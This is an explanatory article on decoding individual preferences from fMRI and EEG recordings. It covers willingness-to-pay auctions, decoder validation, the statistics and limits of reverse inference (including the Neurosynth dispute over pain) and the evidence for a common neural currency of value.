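# Decoding individual preferences from brain activity and the limits of reverse inference

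## What would it mean to read a preference from the brain?

Preference decoding means using measurements of brain activity to try to infer what a person wants. Researchers record a volunteer's brain activity while the volunteer looks at snacks, advertisements or sums of money, then try to predict from the recording which option the volunteer will choose or how much they value it. Psychologists and economists do this to study how people decide, and companies do it to sell things, a practice called neuromarketing. The main tools are functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks oxygen in the blood, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp.

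"Preference" has three meanings in this research. A revealed preference is what a person chooses. A stated preference is what a person says, such as a rating out of ten or an answer to "how much would you pay for this?" The third meaning is subjective value, or how much an option is worth to a person, which most researchers assume underlies the other two. Subjective value can't be observed directly, so researchers estimate it from choices, ratings or bids, and these can disagree. For example, someone may rate a muesli bar above a chocolate bar and then take the chocolate. Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, warn against treating such measures as interchangeable, because finding something pleasant is an emotional state, while wanting it is a motivational one, and the two involve partly different brain circuits.

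What counts as success also depends on which meaning of preference is intended. A researcher who predicts a choice or a rating can check the prediction against the actual choice or rating. Latent value can't be checked this way, so a claim to have read it always depends on an argument about what the measurement means.

### What fMRI and EEG record

fMRI works because active brain tissue draws in more fresh blood than it needs. Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance*, set out the chain of events. Neurons in some patch of brain become busier, and oxygen use there rises by 10–15%. Within about two seconds blood flow to the patch starts to climb, eventually by 30–50%, which more than covers the demand. The fresh blood flushes out deoxygenated haemoglobin, a form of the blood's oxygen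 carrier that disturbs the scanner's magnetic field, and the image at that spot brightens by 0.6–0.8%. This is the BOLD signal (for blood-oxygen-level-dependent). It peaks 4–6 seconds after the neurons became active and takes 12–20 seconds to return to baseline.

The BOLD signal is slow compared with a decision. *Branding the brain* (Plassmann, Ramsøy and Milosavljevic, 2012), a review of brain research on consumers, cites an experiment in which people identified two food brands and chose one in as little as 313 milliseconds. By the time the BOLD signal peaks, the choice is over, and the responses to seeing, comparing and pressing a button have merged into one rise. Faster scanning helps only a little, because the blood response itself is slow (Phillips, Vakilna and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring neural sources from electroencephalography*).

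fMRI's spatial resolution is better. The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, and one voxel can hold about a million brain cells, according to Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?*. That is fine enough to distinguish brain regions but far too coarse to follow individual neurons.

The BOLD signal is also indirect in ways that a better scanner would not fix. *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI* (Logothetis, 2012) describes recordings from monkeys in which the blood response stayed strong after neurons had stopped firing, as long as input kept arriving. BOLD therefore tracks a region's input and internal processing more closely than its output. It also may not distinguish excitation from inhibition, and its size can't be fairly compared between regions.

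Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, tested the link between BOLD and metabolism directly. They scanned 40 healthy people during mental arithmetic and autobiographical memory tasks, and measured blood flow and oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over all the areas where BOLD rose, oxygen use also rose, as the textbook account predicts, but averaged over the areas where BOLD fell, oxygen use did not fall. The tasks involved no valuation, so the 40% figure may not carry over to studies of snack choices. Predicting a choice only requires the signal to go with the choice reliably, whatever its cause. The finding is a bigger problem for researchers who argue that less signal means less neural activity,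 and therefore less value.

EEG has nearly the opposite profile, with timing good to the millisecond but poor location. An electrode on the scalp measures a voltage relative to a reference point such as the earlobe. The voltage comes from currents at the synapses of pyramidal neurons, which stand side by side in the cortex, so their tiny currents add up. It takes millions of synapses to produce a measurable signal. Fluid, skull and scalp blur that signal over centimetres, and many different arrangements of sources inside the head would produce the same pattern outside it. Phillips and colleagues review methods for estimating the sources, all of which have to add assumptions about anatomy or physiology to get a single answer. The response to one event is only 1 to 20 millionths of a volt, and noise hides it on any single occasion. Researchers usually average over hundreds of trials to see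 it, according to *Neural Correlates of Burnout Syndrome Based on Electroencephalography (EEG)* (2025). This is a problem for anyone who hopes to read a choice from one glance at a product. EEG's appeal is that it is cheap and portable.

### Where researchers look

Three brain regions come up repeatedly in this research. The ventral striatum lies deep in the brain, and its main part, the nucleus accumbens (NAcc), responds when people expect money or look at products they might buy. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) sits behind the forehead, low and near the midline, and its activity often rises with the value a person places on an option. The anterior insula is the front of a fold of cortex hidden beneath the side of the brain, and its activity can also rise with the amount people will pay.

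Newton-Fenner and colleagues pooled 24 fMRI studies, with 731 participants in total, that all used the same kind of auction to measure value. They found that activity in all three regions rose with willingness to pay. This group-level result shows where in the brain the correlations from many small studies cluster, but it does not measure how well a scan would recover one person's bid for one item. Inferring from activity in such a region that a person values something is a further step. In *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging*, Henson (2006) follows the psychologist Russell Poldrack in calling this step reverse inference.

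Some of these regions are harder to measure than others. The ventral striatum is too deep for EEG to pick up well. fMRI can measure it, but has trouble with the orbitofrontal cortex, the area above the eyes that overlaps with the vmPFC, because air in the nearby sinuses distorts the magnetic field. Koc and colleagues list this area among those where the signal can drop out.

### How to get an honest valuation

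A study that links brain activity to value needs a separate measure of value. The standard one in economics is willingness to pay, the most a person would give up for an item. Simply asking people for this amount works badly because, if they won't have to pay it, they have no reason to think hard or be frank. On average, they name higher amounts than they pay when the purchase is real, a gap economists call hypothetical bias.

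The usual remedy is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak (BDM) auction. *The hippocampus supports deliberation during value-based decisions* describes a version in which each participant gets $3 and bids between $0 and $3 on each of 60 snacks. The experimenter then draws a random price. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the snack at that price, not at the bid. Otherwise the participant keeps the money.

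Suppose a bag of crisps is worth $1.80 to a participant and every price from $0 to $3 is equally likely. Here is how an honest bid compares with a low bid and a high bid.

| Bid | If the price is $1.20 | If the price is $2.20 | Average gain over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | no purchase | no purchase | 43 cents |
| $1.80 (honest) | buys, 60 cents ahead | no purchase | 54 cents |
| $2.50 | buys, 60 cents ahead | buys, 40 cents behind | 46 cents |

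The low bid never saves any money, because the bid does not set the price. It only rules out purchases at prices between $1.00 and $1.80, which the participant would have been glad to make. The high bid adds purchases at prices between $1.80 and $2.50, all of which cost more than the item is worth to the participant. This reasoning applies to each price separately, so it holds however the experimenter draws the price. When prices are evenly spread, a participant with value *v* who bids *b* gains (*vb* − *b*²/2)/3 on average, which is largest when *b* = *v*.

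By the same formula, a bid that misses the true value by 10 cents costs the participant a sixth of a cent on average. Bidding the true value is still the best strategy in a BDM auction, but participants lose so little by bidding carelessly that their bids contain noise. Bids are also capped at the $3 budget, so a snack worth $5 and a snack worth $3 both receive a bid of $3.

Experimenters have ways to make bids reflect preferences more accurately. In the auction in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?* (2025), participants had $20 and placed hundreds of bids on single items and bundles. The experimenters told them that bidding their true value was the best strategy, and picked one trial at the end to count, so participants had no reason to spread the budget over many bids. The snack study let participants go through all 60 items again and revise their bids, since they made their first bids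 before seeing what else was on offer. Others run the auction inside the scanner. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Encodes Willingness to Pay in Everyday Economic Transactions* (Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel, 2007), hungry people placed real bids for food during fMRI. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex and in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, which is higher up and to the side, tracked the bids.

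### From a recording to a prediction

A decoder is a statistical model that turns a brain recording into a prediction. In a hypothetical experiment, a man in a scanner sees 50 pairs of snacks and picks one from each, knowing he will get to eat one of his picks. For each pair, the researchers record the BOLD signal from 200 voxels and a label, "left" or "right", for the snack he picked. Training the decoder means finding a weight for each voxel so that the weighted sum of the signals predicts the label.

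With 200 weights and only 50 choices, the computer will almost always find weights that predict all 50 correctly, even if the signals are pure noise. A perfect score on the training data is therefore no evidence that the decoder works, so researchers test it on choices left out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they set aside 10 pairs, train on the other 40 and predict the 10, then repeat with a different 10 until they have predicted every pair once. Suppose the decoder gets 33 of the 50 right, or 66%.

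Random guessing would get 25 of the 50 pairs right on average, but it would get 28 or more right about one time in four, and 32 or more about three times in a hundred. The decoder's 33 is therefore probably better than luck, while a score of 28 could easily have been luck. But the chance level is not always 50%. If the man took the left-hand snack 35 times, always guessing "left" would score 70%, compared with the decoder's 66%. And if he had bid on the snacks beforehand, and the higher bid matched his choice in 42 pairs, the decoder should be compared with the bids. It could be well above chance and still predict his choices less accurately than a few minutes of questions.

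How researchers divide the data also matters. If the same chocolate bar appears in both the training pairs and the test pairs, the decoder may have learned how this man's brain responds to the sight of that bar, rather than how much he values it. If all the data come from him, the score doesn't show how well the decoder would work on other people. To measure that, researchers have to train it on some people and test it on others. Even a mean accuracy of 55% that is highly statistically significant across a hundred volunteers can be nearly useless for any one of them.

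The labels used to train a decoder determine whether it predicts choices, ratings or another measure of preference, and no software setting can turn choices or ratings into latent value.

### Why not just watch what people choose?

Choices can be observed without recording brain activity, so the case for a brain readout has to start from the limitations of choices. Sometimes there are no choices to observe, because the product does not exist yet or the person cannot speak or move. Real choices can also be expensive to arrange, since a laboratory can give participants snacks but not houses or operations. Choices are also noisy, and a person offered the same two options twice may switch.

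Choices can also be mistakes, and Plassmann and colleagues collect several examples. People who had to choose quickly tended to pick food in brighter packaging even when they preferred the taste of something else. An item in the centre of a screen was almost 60% more likely to be chosen than similar items elsewhere. Shoppers choosing from a row of five identical stockings favoured the one on the far right, which a difference in what they wanted cannot explain. A brain measurement would help with the packaging error only if it reflected how much people liked the taste and was unaffected by the packaging. If bright packaging also increases activity in the vmPFC, a preference read from that activity would contain the same error.

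Mistakes cause particular trouble for a value learner, an artificial system that tries to infer what a person values in order to act on it. Such a system typically starts from behaviour, which depends on both what the person wants and how well the person pursues it. Suppose a man buys lunch in a café every day. He may like café lunches and be acting sensibly, he may want to save money and be bad at it, or he may not care either way and be following a habit. All three accounts predict tomorrow's purchase equally well, so watching more lunches will not separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferring the simplest account does not solve the problem either. The choice of account affects how the system should help, since it should book him a table if it believes the first and pack him a sandwich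 if it believes the second. The learner needs some assumption or some evidence from outside the behaviour, and a recording of the man's brain as he looks at the menu is one possible source.

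## When does activity in a brain region reveal a mental process?

Suppose the man looking at the café menu is in a scanner, and his nucleus accumbens becomes more active when he gets to the soup. Concluding that he wants the soup is a reverse inference, because it infers a mental process from brain activity. Researchers often make such inferences based on where the activity occurs. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, describes an experiment in which people could punish a partner who had cheated them in an economic game. Activity rose in the dorsal striatum, which lies above the accumbens, and the researchers concluded that people find such punishment rewarding. Another team scanned rats, saw more activity in the striatum while pups suckled than after a dose of cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

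### The form of the inference

Poldrack sets out the reasoning in three steps. First, brain area Z was active during a task in the present study. Second, in earlier studies, area Z was active when people engaged in mental process X. Third, people in the present study were therefore engaged in X.

The conclusion may be true, but it doesn't follow from the earlier studies. They showed that X comes with activity in Z, but other processes may activate Z too. This mistake is called affirming the consequent. It is like concluding from wet grass that it rained, when a sprinkler could also have wet the grass. The argument would be valid if Z were active only during X, but many regions are active during more than one process. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* gives an example from research on shoppers. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds when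 people face conflicting information, so a researcher who sees activity there may conclude that a shopper is torn. But the same region also responds when people gain or lose rewards.

An invalid argument can still be reasonable. A doctor who sees a fever and white spots on the tonsils, and suspects strep throat, also reasons backwards from effects to a cause. Philosophers call this abduction. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak use of abduction, to pick out a hypothesis worth testing, from a strong use, to accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals do. Poldrack allowed for abduction from the start. Poldrack (2013), in *Is reverse inference a fallacy?*, objected to the phrase "reverse inference fallacy", which had begun to spread through peer reviews. He complained instead that researchers relied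 too heavily on the inference, whose strength depends on probabilities.

### How far an activation should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a process is going on, given that a region is active. The vertical bar means "given".

P(process | activation) = P(activation | process) × P(process) / [P(activation | process) × P(process) + P(activation | no process) × P(no process)]

P(process) is the prior, the probability one would give the process before seeing the scan. The result on the left is the posterior, the probability after seeing it. The arithmetic is easier in odds. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by a number called the Bayes factor:

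Bayes factor = P(activation | process) / P(activation | no process)

This ratio is the region's selectivity. If a region is active in 80% of cases whether or not people are using working memory, the Bayes factor is 1 and the activity is no evidence of working memory.

Poldrack calculated the Bayes factor for the well-known link between Broca's area and language. He used BrainMap, a database of published imaging results that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers. He defined a cube 20 mm wide in the left frontal lobe, around a point that an earlier study had linked to processing both the sound and the meaning of words. He then counted the comparisons that reported activity inside the cube.

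| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |
| Share with activity | 19.1% | 8.5% |

The Bayes factor is the first percentage divided by the second, or about 2.3. With a prior of 0.5, the posterior is 0.191 / (0.191 + 0.085), which is 0.69. A prior of 0.1 rises to 0.20, and a prior of 0.9 rises to 0.95. By a common convention, a Bayes factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, one between 3 and 10 is moderate and one above 10 is strong.

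The scan supplies the same weak evidence in all three cases, so the 0.95 comes almost entirely from the prior. This matters because some researchers rank explanations of an activation by their posteriors and others by their Bayes factors, and the two rankings can differ, as Calzavarini and Cevolani point out. The absence of activity is even weaker evidence. Four out of five language comparisons had no reported activity in the cube, so finding none there should lower a prior of 0.5 only to 0.47.

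The prior should come from the task. Volunteers who are reading sentences are almost certainly processing language, whatever the scan shows, while those matching shades of grey probably are not. Poldrack notes that researchers usually resort to reverse inference when the task did not directly manipulate the process they are inferring, and in those cases the prior is low.

In *Reverse inference is not a fallacy per se*, Hutzler (2014) defended reverse inference by proposing to calculate the probabilities within a single kind of task, using only evidence from that task. The inference can then be quite informative. Poldrack accepted the analysis and said that he and Anthony Wagner had made the same point about the left prefrontal cortex in *What Can Neuroimaging Tell Us About the Mind?* (Poldrack and Wagner, 2004), which reviewed evidence linking the sound and the meaning of words to different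 parts of that region. But he objected that researchers rarely make reverse inferences this way, and mostly make them about tasks where they don't know what to expect.

Preference research fits Hutzler's proposal better than most research, since experimenters can repeat the same snack-choosing task as often as they like. But we already know without a brain scan that people choosing between snacks are comparing them. Researchers still need to find out which snack a given person values more, and the task provides no prior for that.

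Behaviour can also help show whether a mental process is involved. Poldrack's example is a study that inferred emotion from brain activity while people considered moral dilemmas. In dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, people took longer to answer when they approved of the act than when they disapproved, as if they had to overcome an emotional reaction. In less personal dilemmas the pattern was the opposite. If the response times do reflect an emotional reaction, they raise the prior probability that emotion was involved, so the inference needs less support from the scan.

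### Region size and the contents of the database

Selectivity also depends on how much of the brain counts as "the region". When Poldrack repeated his search with cubes of different sizes around the same point, the Bayes factor was 4.5 for a cube 4 mm wide, 2.4 for 12 mm, 2.3 for 20 mm and 1.7 for 40 mm. With a prior of 0.5, the smallest cube gives a posterior of 0.82 and the largest gives 0.63. A bigger cube includes more tissue with other functions, so more unrelated tasks activate some part of it. The patch of cortex that researchers often equate with Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube, so the Bayes factor behind many claims about "activity in Broca's area" is around 2.

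Shrinking the region helps only up to a point. A 4 mm cube is only slightly bigger than a voxel, and brains differ enough in shape that the same coordinates can correspond to different tissue in different people.

About 27% of BrainMap's comparisons concerned language. With that share as the prior, activity in the 20 mm cube gives a posterior of 45%, because 166 of the 365 comparisons that reported activity there concerned language. But the 27% reflects what scientists had chosen to study and publish by 2005. It doesn't indicate how much of the day people spend processing language, or what one volunteer is doing at one moment.

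Changing the prior fixes only part of this problem, because the Bayes factor also depends on which experiments are in the database. P(activation | no process) is an average over every other kind of task. If BrainMap held thousands more experiments on flashing checkerboards, which are unlikely to activate Broca's area, the area would look more selective for language even though the brain had not changed. BrainMap's categories are also coarse. A volunteer in a memory experiment may silently repeat a list of words, and any resulting activity would be counted as a response to something other than language.

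### From "reward" to "this person wants this item"

In 2010 researchers applied Poldrack's method to the accumbens and reward, searching BrainMap's fMRI studies for activity in a box covering the accumbens on both sides of the brain. Of the 68 studies with a reward task, 27 (40%) reported activity there, compared with 59 (4.6%) of the 1,283 studies without one. The Bayes factor is 8.6, near the top of the moderate range. Here are the posteriors it gives, next to those for Broca's area.

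| Prior | Language, given activity in Broca's area | Reward, given activity in the accumbens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

By this measure, activity in the accumbens is much better evidence of reward than activity in Broca's area is of language. Part of the gap may come from region size, as the accumbens box had less than half the volume of Poldrack's 20 mm cube. The figure may also be inflated because researchers who expect reward to activate the accumbens are more likely to look for activity there and report it. Only 5% of the studies used reward tasks, so 59 of the 86 studies that found accumbens activity did not involve reward. And 41 of the 68 reward studies reported no accumbens activity, so its absence is poor evidence that someone is indifferent.

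Even if the 0.90 is right, it is not the probability that a person prefers a particular item. It describes a published study, which typically reports a group average, and one person's response to one item is far noisier. It also concerns whether a task involved reward, such as winning money in a game. The man with the menu may find both the soup and the sandwich rewarding, and accumbens activity for both would not show which he prefers.

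The comparison group is a problem too. The 8.6 comes from comparing reward tasks with everything else in BrainMap, most of which is not a plausible alternative to wanting soup. The philosopher Edouard Machery has proposed a version of reverse inference that would help. As Calzavarini and Cevolani explain, he drops the priors and compares rival hypotheses only by how probable each makes the activation. One rival to wanting is surprise, because the accumbens responds strongly when something turns out better than expected. If surprise produced accumbens activity in, say, 30% of studies, the activity would favour reward over surprise by only 40 to 30, or about 1.3 to 1.

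Machery's approach usefully makes researchers name the alternatives and spares them from inventing a prior. But it can't give the probability that the man wants the soup, which anyone ordering for him would need. He may also be both surprised and hungry for soup, in which case the two hypotheses are not really rivals.

For a preference, the two hypotheses are that he prefers the soup and that he prefers the sandwich. If, in earlier tests, his accumbens responded more to the option he went on to choose in 60% of pairs, a stronger response to the soup has a Bayes factor of 60/40, or 1.5, in favour of the soup. If his ratings matched his choices in 80% of pairs, a higher rating for the sandwich has a Bayes factor of 4 in favour of the sandwich. If he now rates the sandwich higher but his accumbens responds more to the soup, and the two measures err independently, the odds still favour the sandwich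 by 4/1.5, or about 2.7 to 1. The scan has lowered the probability that he will choose the sandwich from 80% to 73%. Researchers can't get figures like these from the BrainMap counts and have to record brain activity and choices in the same people.

Poldrack notes that inferring a mental process from behaviour is also a reverse inference, so the same test applies to choices and ratings. Ordering the soup is good evidence that the man wants it only if he would probably have ordered something else had he wanted something else. Habit or the layout of the menu can weaken that link. A brain measure can therefore be useful without meeting a fixed standard of selectivity, as long as it adds evidence that the man's behaviour has not already supplied.

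### Neurosynth and the dispute over pain

A bigger database would probably give a better measure of selectivity. Neurosynth, which Tal Yarkoni and colleagues introduced in 2011, replaces manual coding with text mining. The software collects the coordinates of brain activity from published papers, along with terms that each paper uses more than once per thousand words. For any term and any location in the brain, it compares how often papers with and without the term report activity there. It then applies Bayes' rule with a prior of 0.5 for every term. Calzavarini and Cevolani say it covers more than 14,000 studies.

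Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015), in *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, used 10,903 of these studies to try to settle a long argument about what the upper part of the anterior cingulate does. They confirmed that tasks involving pain, executive control (such as holding a plan in mind), conflicting information and salience (whatever grabs attention) all activate it. They then tried to infer the mental process from the activity at eight points along the region's midline. The evidence for "pain" passed their threshold at seven points, "conflict" at one, and "executive" and "salience" at none. When they ranked all of Neurosynth's psychological terms, "pain" came top at six points. They concluded that pain is the best interpretation of activity in the region.

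In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain*, Yarkoni (2015), who created Neurosynth, accepted that parts of the region respond preferentially in pain studies, but argued that Lieberman and Eisenberger had used the wrong statistic to rank terms. They had used the Z-score, which measures how strong the evidence is that an association exists. A Z-score grows with the amount of data, so a weak association examined in many studies can outrank a strong one examined in few. When Yarkoni ranked terms by posterior probability, "pain" often no longer came first. At one point in the region, "experiencing" scored 86% and "pain" 82%. At another, "incentive delay", the name of a task in which people try to win money, scored 84%, and "nociceptive", a technical word for pain signals, scored 83%. A researcher who saw activity at that second point could argue for reward about as well as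 for pain.

Lieberman and Eisenberger avoided posteriors because these can be inflated for terms that appear in few studies. Yarkoni agreed that such estimates are unstable, but said the remedy is to withhold judgement until there are more data. He also compared pain with other topics, using only studies that mentioned one topic but not the other. Pain studies reported activation in the region more often than studies of emotion or touch, but did not differ reliably from studies of salience, fear or the control of bodily functions such as heart rate. Those tests drew on only a few hundred studies, so they may have missed real differences, but they did not support the claim that the region is selective for pain.

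In *Pain in the ACC?*, Wager, Atlas and colleagues examined one of the seven points that had appeared selective for pain. They found 647 studies with activity within 8 mm of it and used titles and abstracts to sort the first 240 by topic. Only 12% of those 240 were about pain. Attention accounted for 19%, according to *The search for pain biomarkers in the human brain*.

Most of the difference between 82% and 12%, which both come from the same database, is due to the prior. A posterior of 82% with a prior of 0.5 implies a Bayes factor of about 4.6. But only 410 of the 10,903 studies, under 4%, counted as using the term "pain". With that share as the prior, the same Bayes factor gives a posterior of 15%, close to what Wager and colleagues found by hand at a different point in the region.

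Lieberman and Eisenberger had warned against reading 82% as the chance that an activation came from a pain study. Torre, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Reply to Wager et al*, defended equal priors as "fair", which is reasonable for comparing terms because equal priors keep a topic from ranking higher merely because many people study it. The 12% figure, by contrast, would rise if more laboratories took up pain research. Neither figure is the probability that a particular person in a scanner is in pain. A Bayes factor of 4.6 against the average paper, with several other terms scoring about as high, is too weak to support the claim that the region is selective.

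More studies would not have settled the matter, for reasons that also apply to reward. Neurosynth counts words, and a paper can use the word "pain" often without its volunteers feeling any. Some experiences are also easier to produce in a scanner than others. A heated probe on the arm reliably hurts, whereas the pictures used to induce fear or disgust have mild effects. As Yarkoni points out, a region that played the same part in pain and emotion would therefore look like a pain region. Winning cash in a scanner is probably a stronger experience than looking at a picture of yoghurt, so the accumbens figures, which come from reward tasks, may overstate how well activity there reveals mild liking.

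The region may have several functions. It contains about 550 million neurons, by Wager and colleagues' estimate, and recordings from individual neurons show that only a small minority respond to pain. Others respond to attention, movement or expected reward. Counting how often the whole region is active can't separate these groups, which is one reason researchers turned to decoders that use patterns across many voxels. The argument continues. A decade after the pain claim, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Book of Posters*) scanned 23 people to test whether the region serves a form of control common to emotion, cognition and pain, and described the existing evidence for that idea as limited.

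Calzavarini and Cevolani consider the pain claim a clear case of strong abduction. It met a standard objection to such reasoning, that the best explanation considered may still be a bad one if better ones were left out. Lieberman and Eisenberger's main comparison included only four groups of terms. Yarkoni went on to say that researchers can conclude "almost nothing" about whether pain is present from activity in the region. Calzavarini and Cevolani find this too pessimistic, because scientists have not yet agreed on how to compare competing explanations of an activation. They may be right about the long run, but without an agreed way to rank explanations, the method is not ready to be used to infer what a particular person feels or wants.

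Calzavarini and Cevolani's case for the weak use of reverse inference is more convincing. Poldrack wrote in 2011 that reverse inference can be very useful for generating hypotheses, especially when it draws on real data rather than an informal reading of the literature. Calzavarini and Cevolani's best example concerns the striatum. In 2016, Wolfgang Pauli and colleagues used Neurosynth to divide it into five zones and find the terms associated with activity in each. The ventral striatum was associated with "rewards", "losses" and "craving", much as expected, although the link to both rewards and losses makes it hard to infer what someone likes from activity there. The back of the caudate nucleus, which is part of the dorsal striatum, was associated with working memory and arithmetic, a link that earlier researchers had mostly overlooked. People deciding whether to punish a cheat in an economic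 game also have to do arithmetic and remember moves. Activity in their dorsal striatum could reflect that work as well as any pleasure in revenge, and an experimenter could test this by varying the difficulty of the arithmetic while keeping the punishment the same.

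## Does the brain carry one value signal that could be read?

Activity in the striatum is hard to interpret because reward, surprise and mental arithmetic can all produce it. Preferences would be easier to decode if some brain signal represented value and nothing else. Many neuroeconomists, who study economic choice by measuring the brain, think there is such a signal. According to their common-currency hypothesis, the brain places all options, however different, on a single scale of value, and the person chooses the one that ranks highest. For example, if a man in a café values soup at 6, a sandwich at 4 and an hour in the sun at 7, he will leave to sit in the sun.

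Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires the scale to record how much better the soup is than the sandwich, not just that it ranks higher. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, set a stricter condition, that the soup must have a value that doesn't depend on what the man compares it with. They doubt that the brain meets this condition.

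The hypothesis is appealing partly because it gives the brain less to store. Someone who knows 100 goods needs only 100 values to choose between any two of them. Storing a preference for every pair would take 4,950 entries, and someone who stopped liking soup would have to revise 99 of them. Sripada calls this the "How else?" argument. It gives a reason to look for a common currency, but brains don't always work in the simplest way.

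Discussions of the evidence often merge three claims: that a brain region responds to many kinds of reward, that it uses the same code for all of them, and that this code causes the choice. The earlier claims can be true without the later ones. A region could respond to food and money through two separate but intermixed sets of neurons. It could also use one code for both and only reflect a decision made elsewhere.

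### One region, many rewards

There is good evidence that the same regions respond to very different rewards. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes a 2009 study in which Vikram Chib and colleagues had people bid on snacks, trinkets and money. Activity in one part of the vmPFC rose with the bids for all three. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher (2012) pooled the locations earlier studies reported in and around the vmPFC, and found that those for different kinds of reward overlapped. A 2014 meta-analysis by John Clithero and Antonio Rangel also found evidence of a core valuation system.

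Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013), in *The valuation system*, combined 206 fMRI studies with 3,857 participants to search the whole brain. For each point in the brain, they counted the studies that reported a peak of activity within 10 mm. Of the 200 studies in which activity somewhere rose with value, 145 had a peak in the striatum and 112 had one in the vmPFC. The kind of reward made little difference in the vmPFC, where 56% of studies reported a peak when people received money and 52% did when people received something they could enjoy immediately, such as juice, music or a picture of an attractive face. Parts of the striatum responded more consistently to money.

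Bartra and colleagues then looked for brain areas that passed five tests. Activity had to rise with value more often than it fell, and it had to rise when people were deciding, when they received the outcome, for money, and for immediate pleasures. Two areas, each about 4 cubic centimetres, passed all five tests, one in the ventral striatum and one in the vmPFC.

These counts show where effects appear but not how large they are. They also come from very mixed tasks, which may distort which regions emerge, but Newton-Fenner and colleagues found both regions using auctions alone. The overlap is unlikely to be an accident. But a 4-cubic-centimetre patch holds an enormous number of neurons, so overlap on that scale can't show that food and money share a neural code.

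### The same code for different goods

Recordings from single neurons come closer to showing a shared code. In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys choosing between juices in varying amounts. They used each monkey's choices to work out what each juice was worth to it. For example, if a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice as often as three drops of apple when offered both, a drop of grape is worth three of apple to that monkey.

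*Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* describes the three groups of cells identified in this research. Offer value cells track the value of one particular good, chosen juice cells register which juice the monkey picks, and chosen value cells track the value of whatever it picks. A chosen value cell would respond about equally to one drop of grape juice and three of apple if the monkey valued them equally. Other experiments suggest that such neurons track a reward's current value. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025), orbitofrontal neurons that respond to an odour respond less once the animal has drunk its fill of the juice paired with it.

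Hayden and Niv point out that some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fire more as value rises, others fire less, and most show no relationship to value. Scanners can't isolate these cells, so the increases and decreases in firing within one voxel could partly cancel out.

In 2013 researchers in Dublin used a decoder to look for a value code shared across different types of item. Thirteen volunteers bid between €0 and €4 for an 80% chance of getting each of 120 items, divided evenly between food, sums of money and trinkets such as books and DVDs. For each volunteer, the researchers split each category into a high-value half and a low-value half, trained a decoder to tell the halves apart in one category, then tested it on another. If food and trinkets had separate codes, a decoder trained on food would do no better than chance on trinkets. The researchers also removed the overall rise in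 activity that went with higher bids, so the decoder had to rely on finer patterns across voxels.

In one part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the decoder beat chance for all six combinations of training and test categories. Even for the weakest combination, average accuracy was 2.4 standard errors above 50%. On the brain's underside, the researchers found one patch where the decoder worked only for food and another where it worked only for trinkets, but none specific to money. The vmPFC seems to contain both a general code and codes tied to particular goods.

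Volunteers bid zero by pressing nothing, so the decoder might have picked up the difference between moving a finger and keeping still. When the researchers dropped the zero bids, the effect shrank to 1.9 standard errors and was no longer significant after correction for the number of places they had searched. However, they also found a general code in older data where every bid required a button press, which makes the finger explanation less likely.

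Another limitation is that the researchers split each category at its own midpoint, so the decoder never had to compare a snack with a trinket. It could succeed if brain activity for "better than most snacks" resembled activity for "better than most trinkets", even if the brain had no exchange rate between the two, which a common currency requires. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023), which is sceptical of the hypothesis, describes an experiment in which activity in the rear part of the vmPFC tracked the rate at which people traded money for a look at attractive faces. That result is closer to what the hypothesis predicts.

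Hayden and Niv propose a tougher test. Values in a true currency should add up, so two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce about the same pattern of firing as a single offer of 0.10 ml. In Erin Rich and Joni Wallis's experiment, a decoder could distinguish four amounts of juice from activity in monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, but it might have learned four separate labels with no ranking among them. As of 2021, Hayden and Niv knew of nobody who had run the addition test.

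### Does the signal drive the choice?

To find out whether a value signal causes choices, researchers have to interfere with it. The best evidence that the brain uses the signal comes from electrically stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys. Sébastien Ballesta and colleagues did this in 2020 and causally linked the offer values there to the monkeys' choices. *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (2022) found that weak stimulation disrupted the comparison between offers but left the offer values unchanged.

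Other experiments point the other way. *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports that switching off the medial or the lateral part of the orbitofrontal cortex in rats did not change their economic choices. In *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*, Miller, Botvinick and Brody concluded that rats use the values represented there to learn from outcomes rather than to choose what to do next. The conflicting results come from different species and tasks. It may also be that no single region is indispensable. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) also lists value signals in the medial prefrontal cortex, the striatum and the thalamus, and interfering with any of these can affect decisions.

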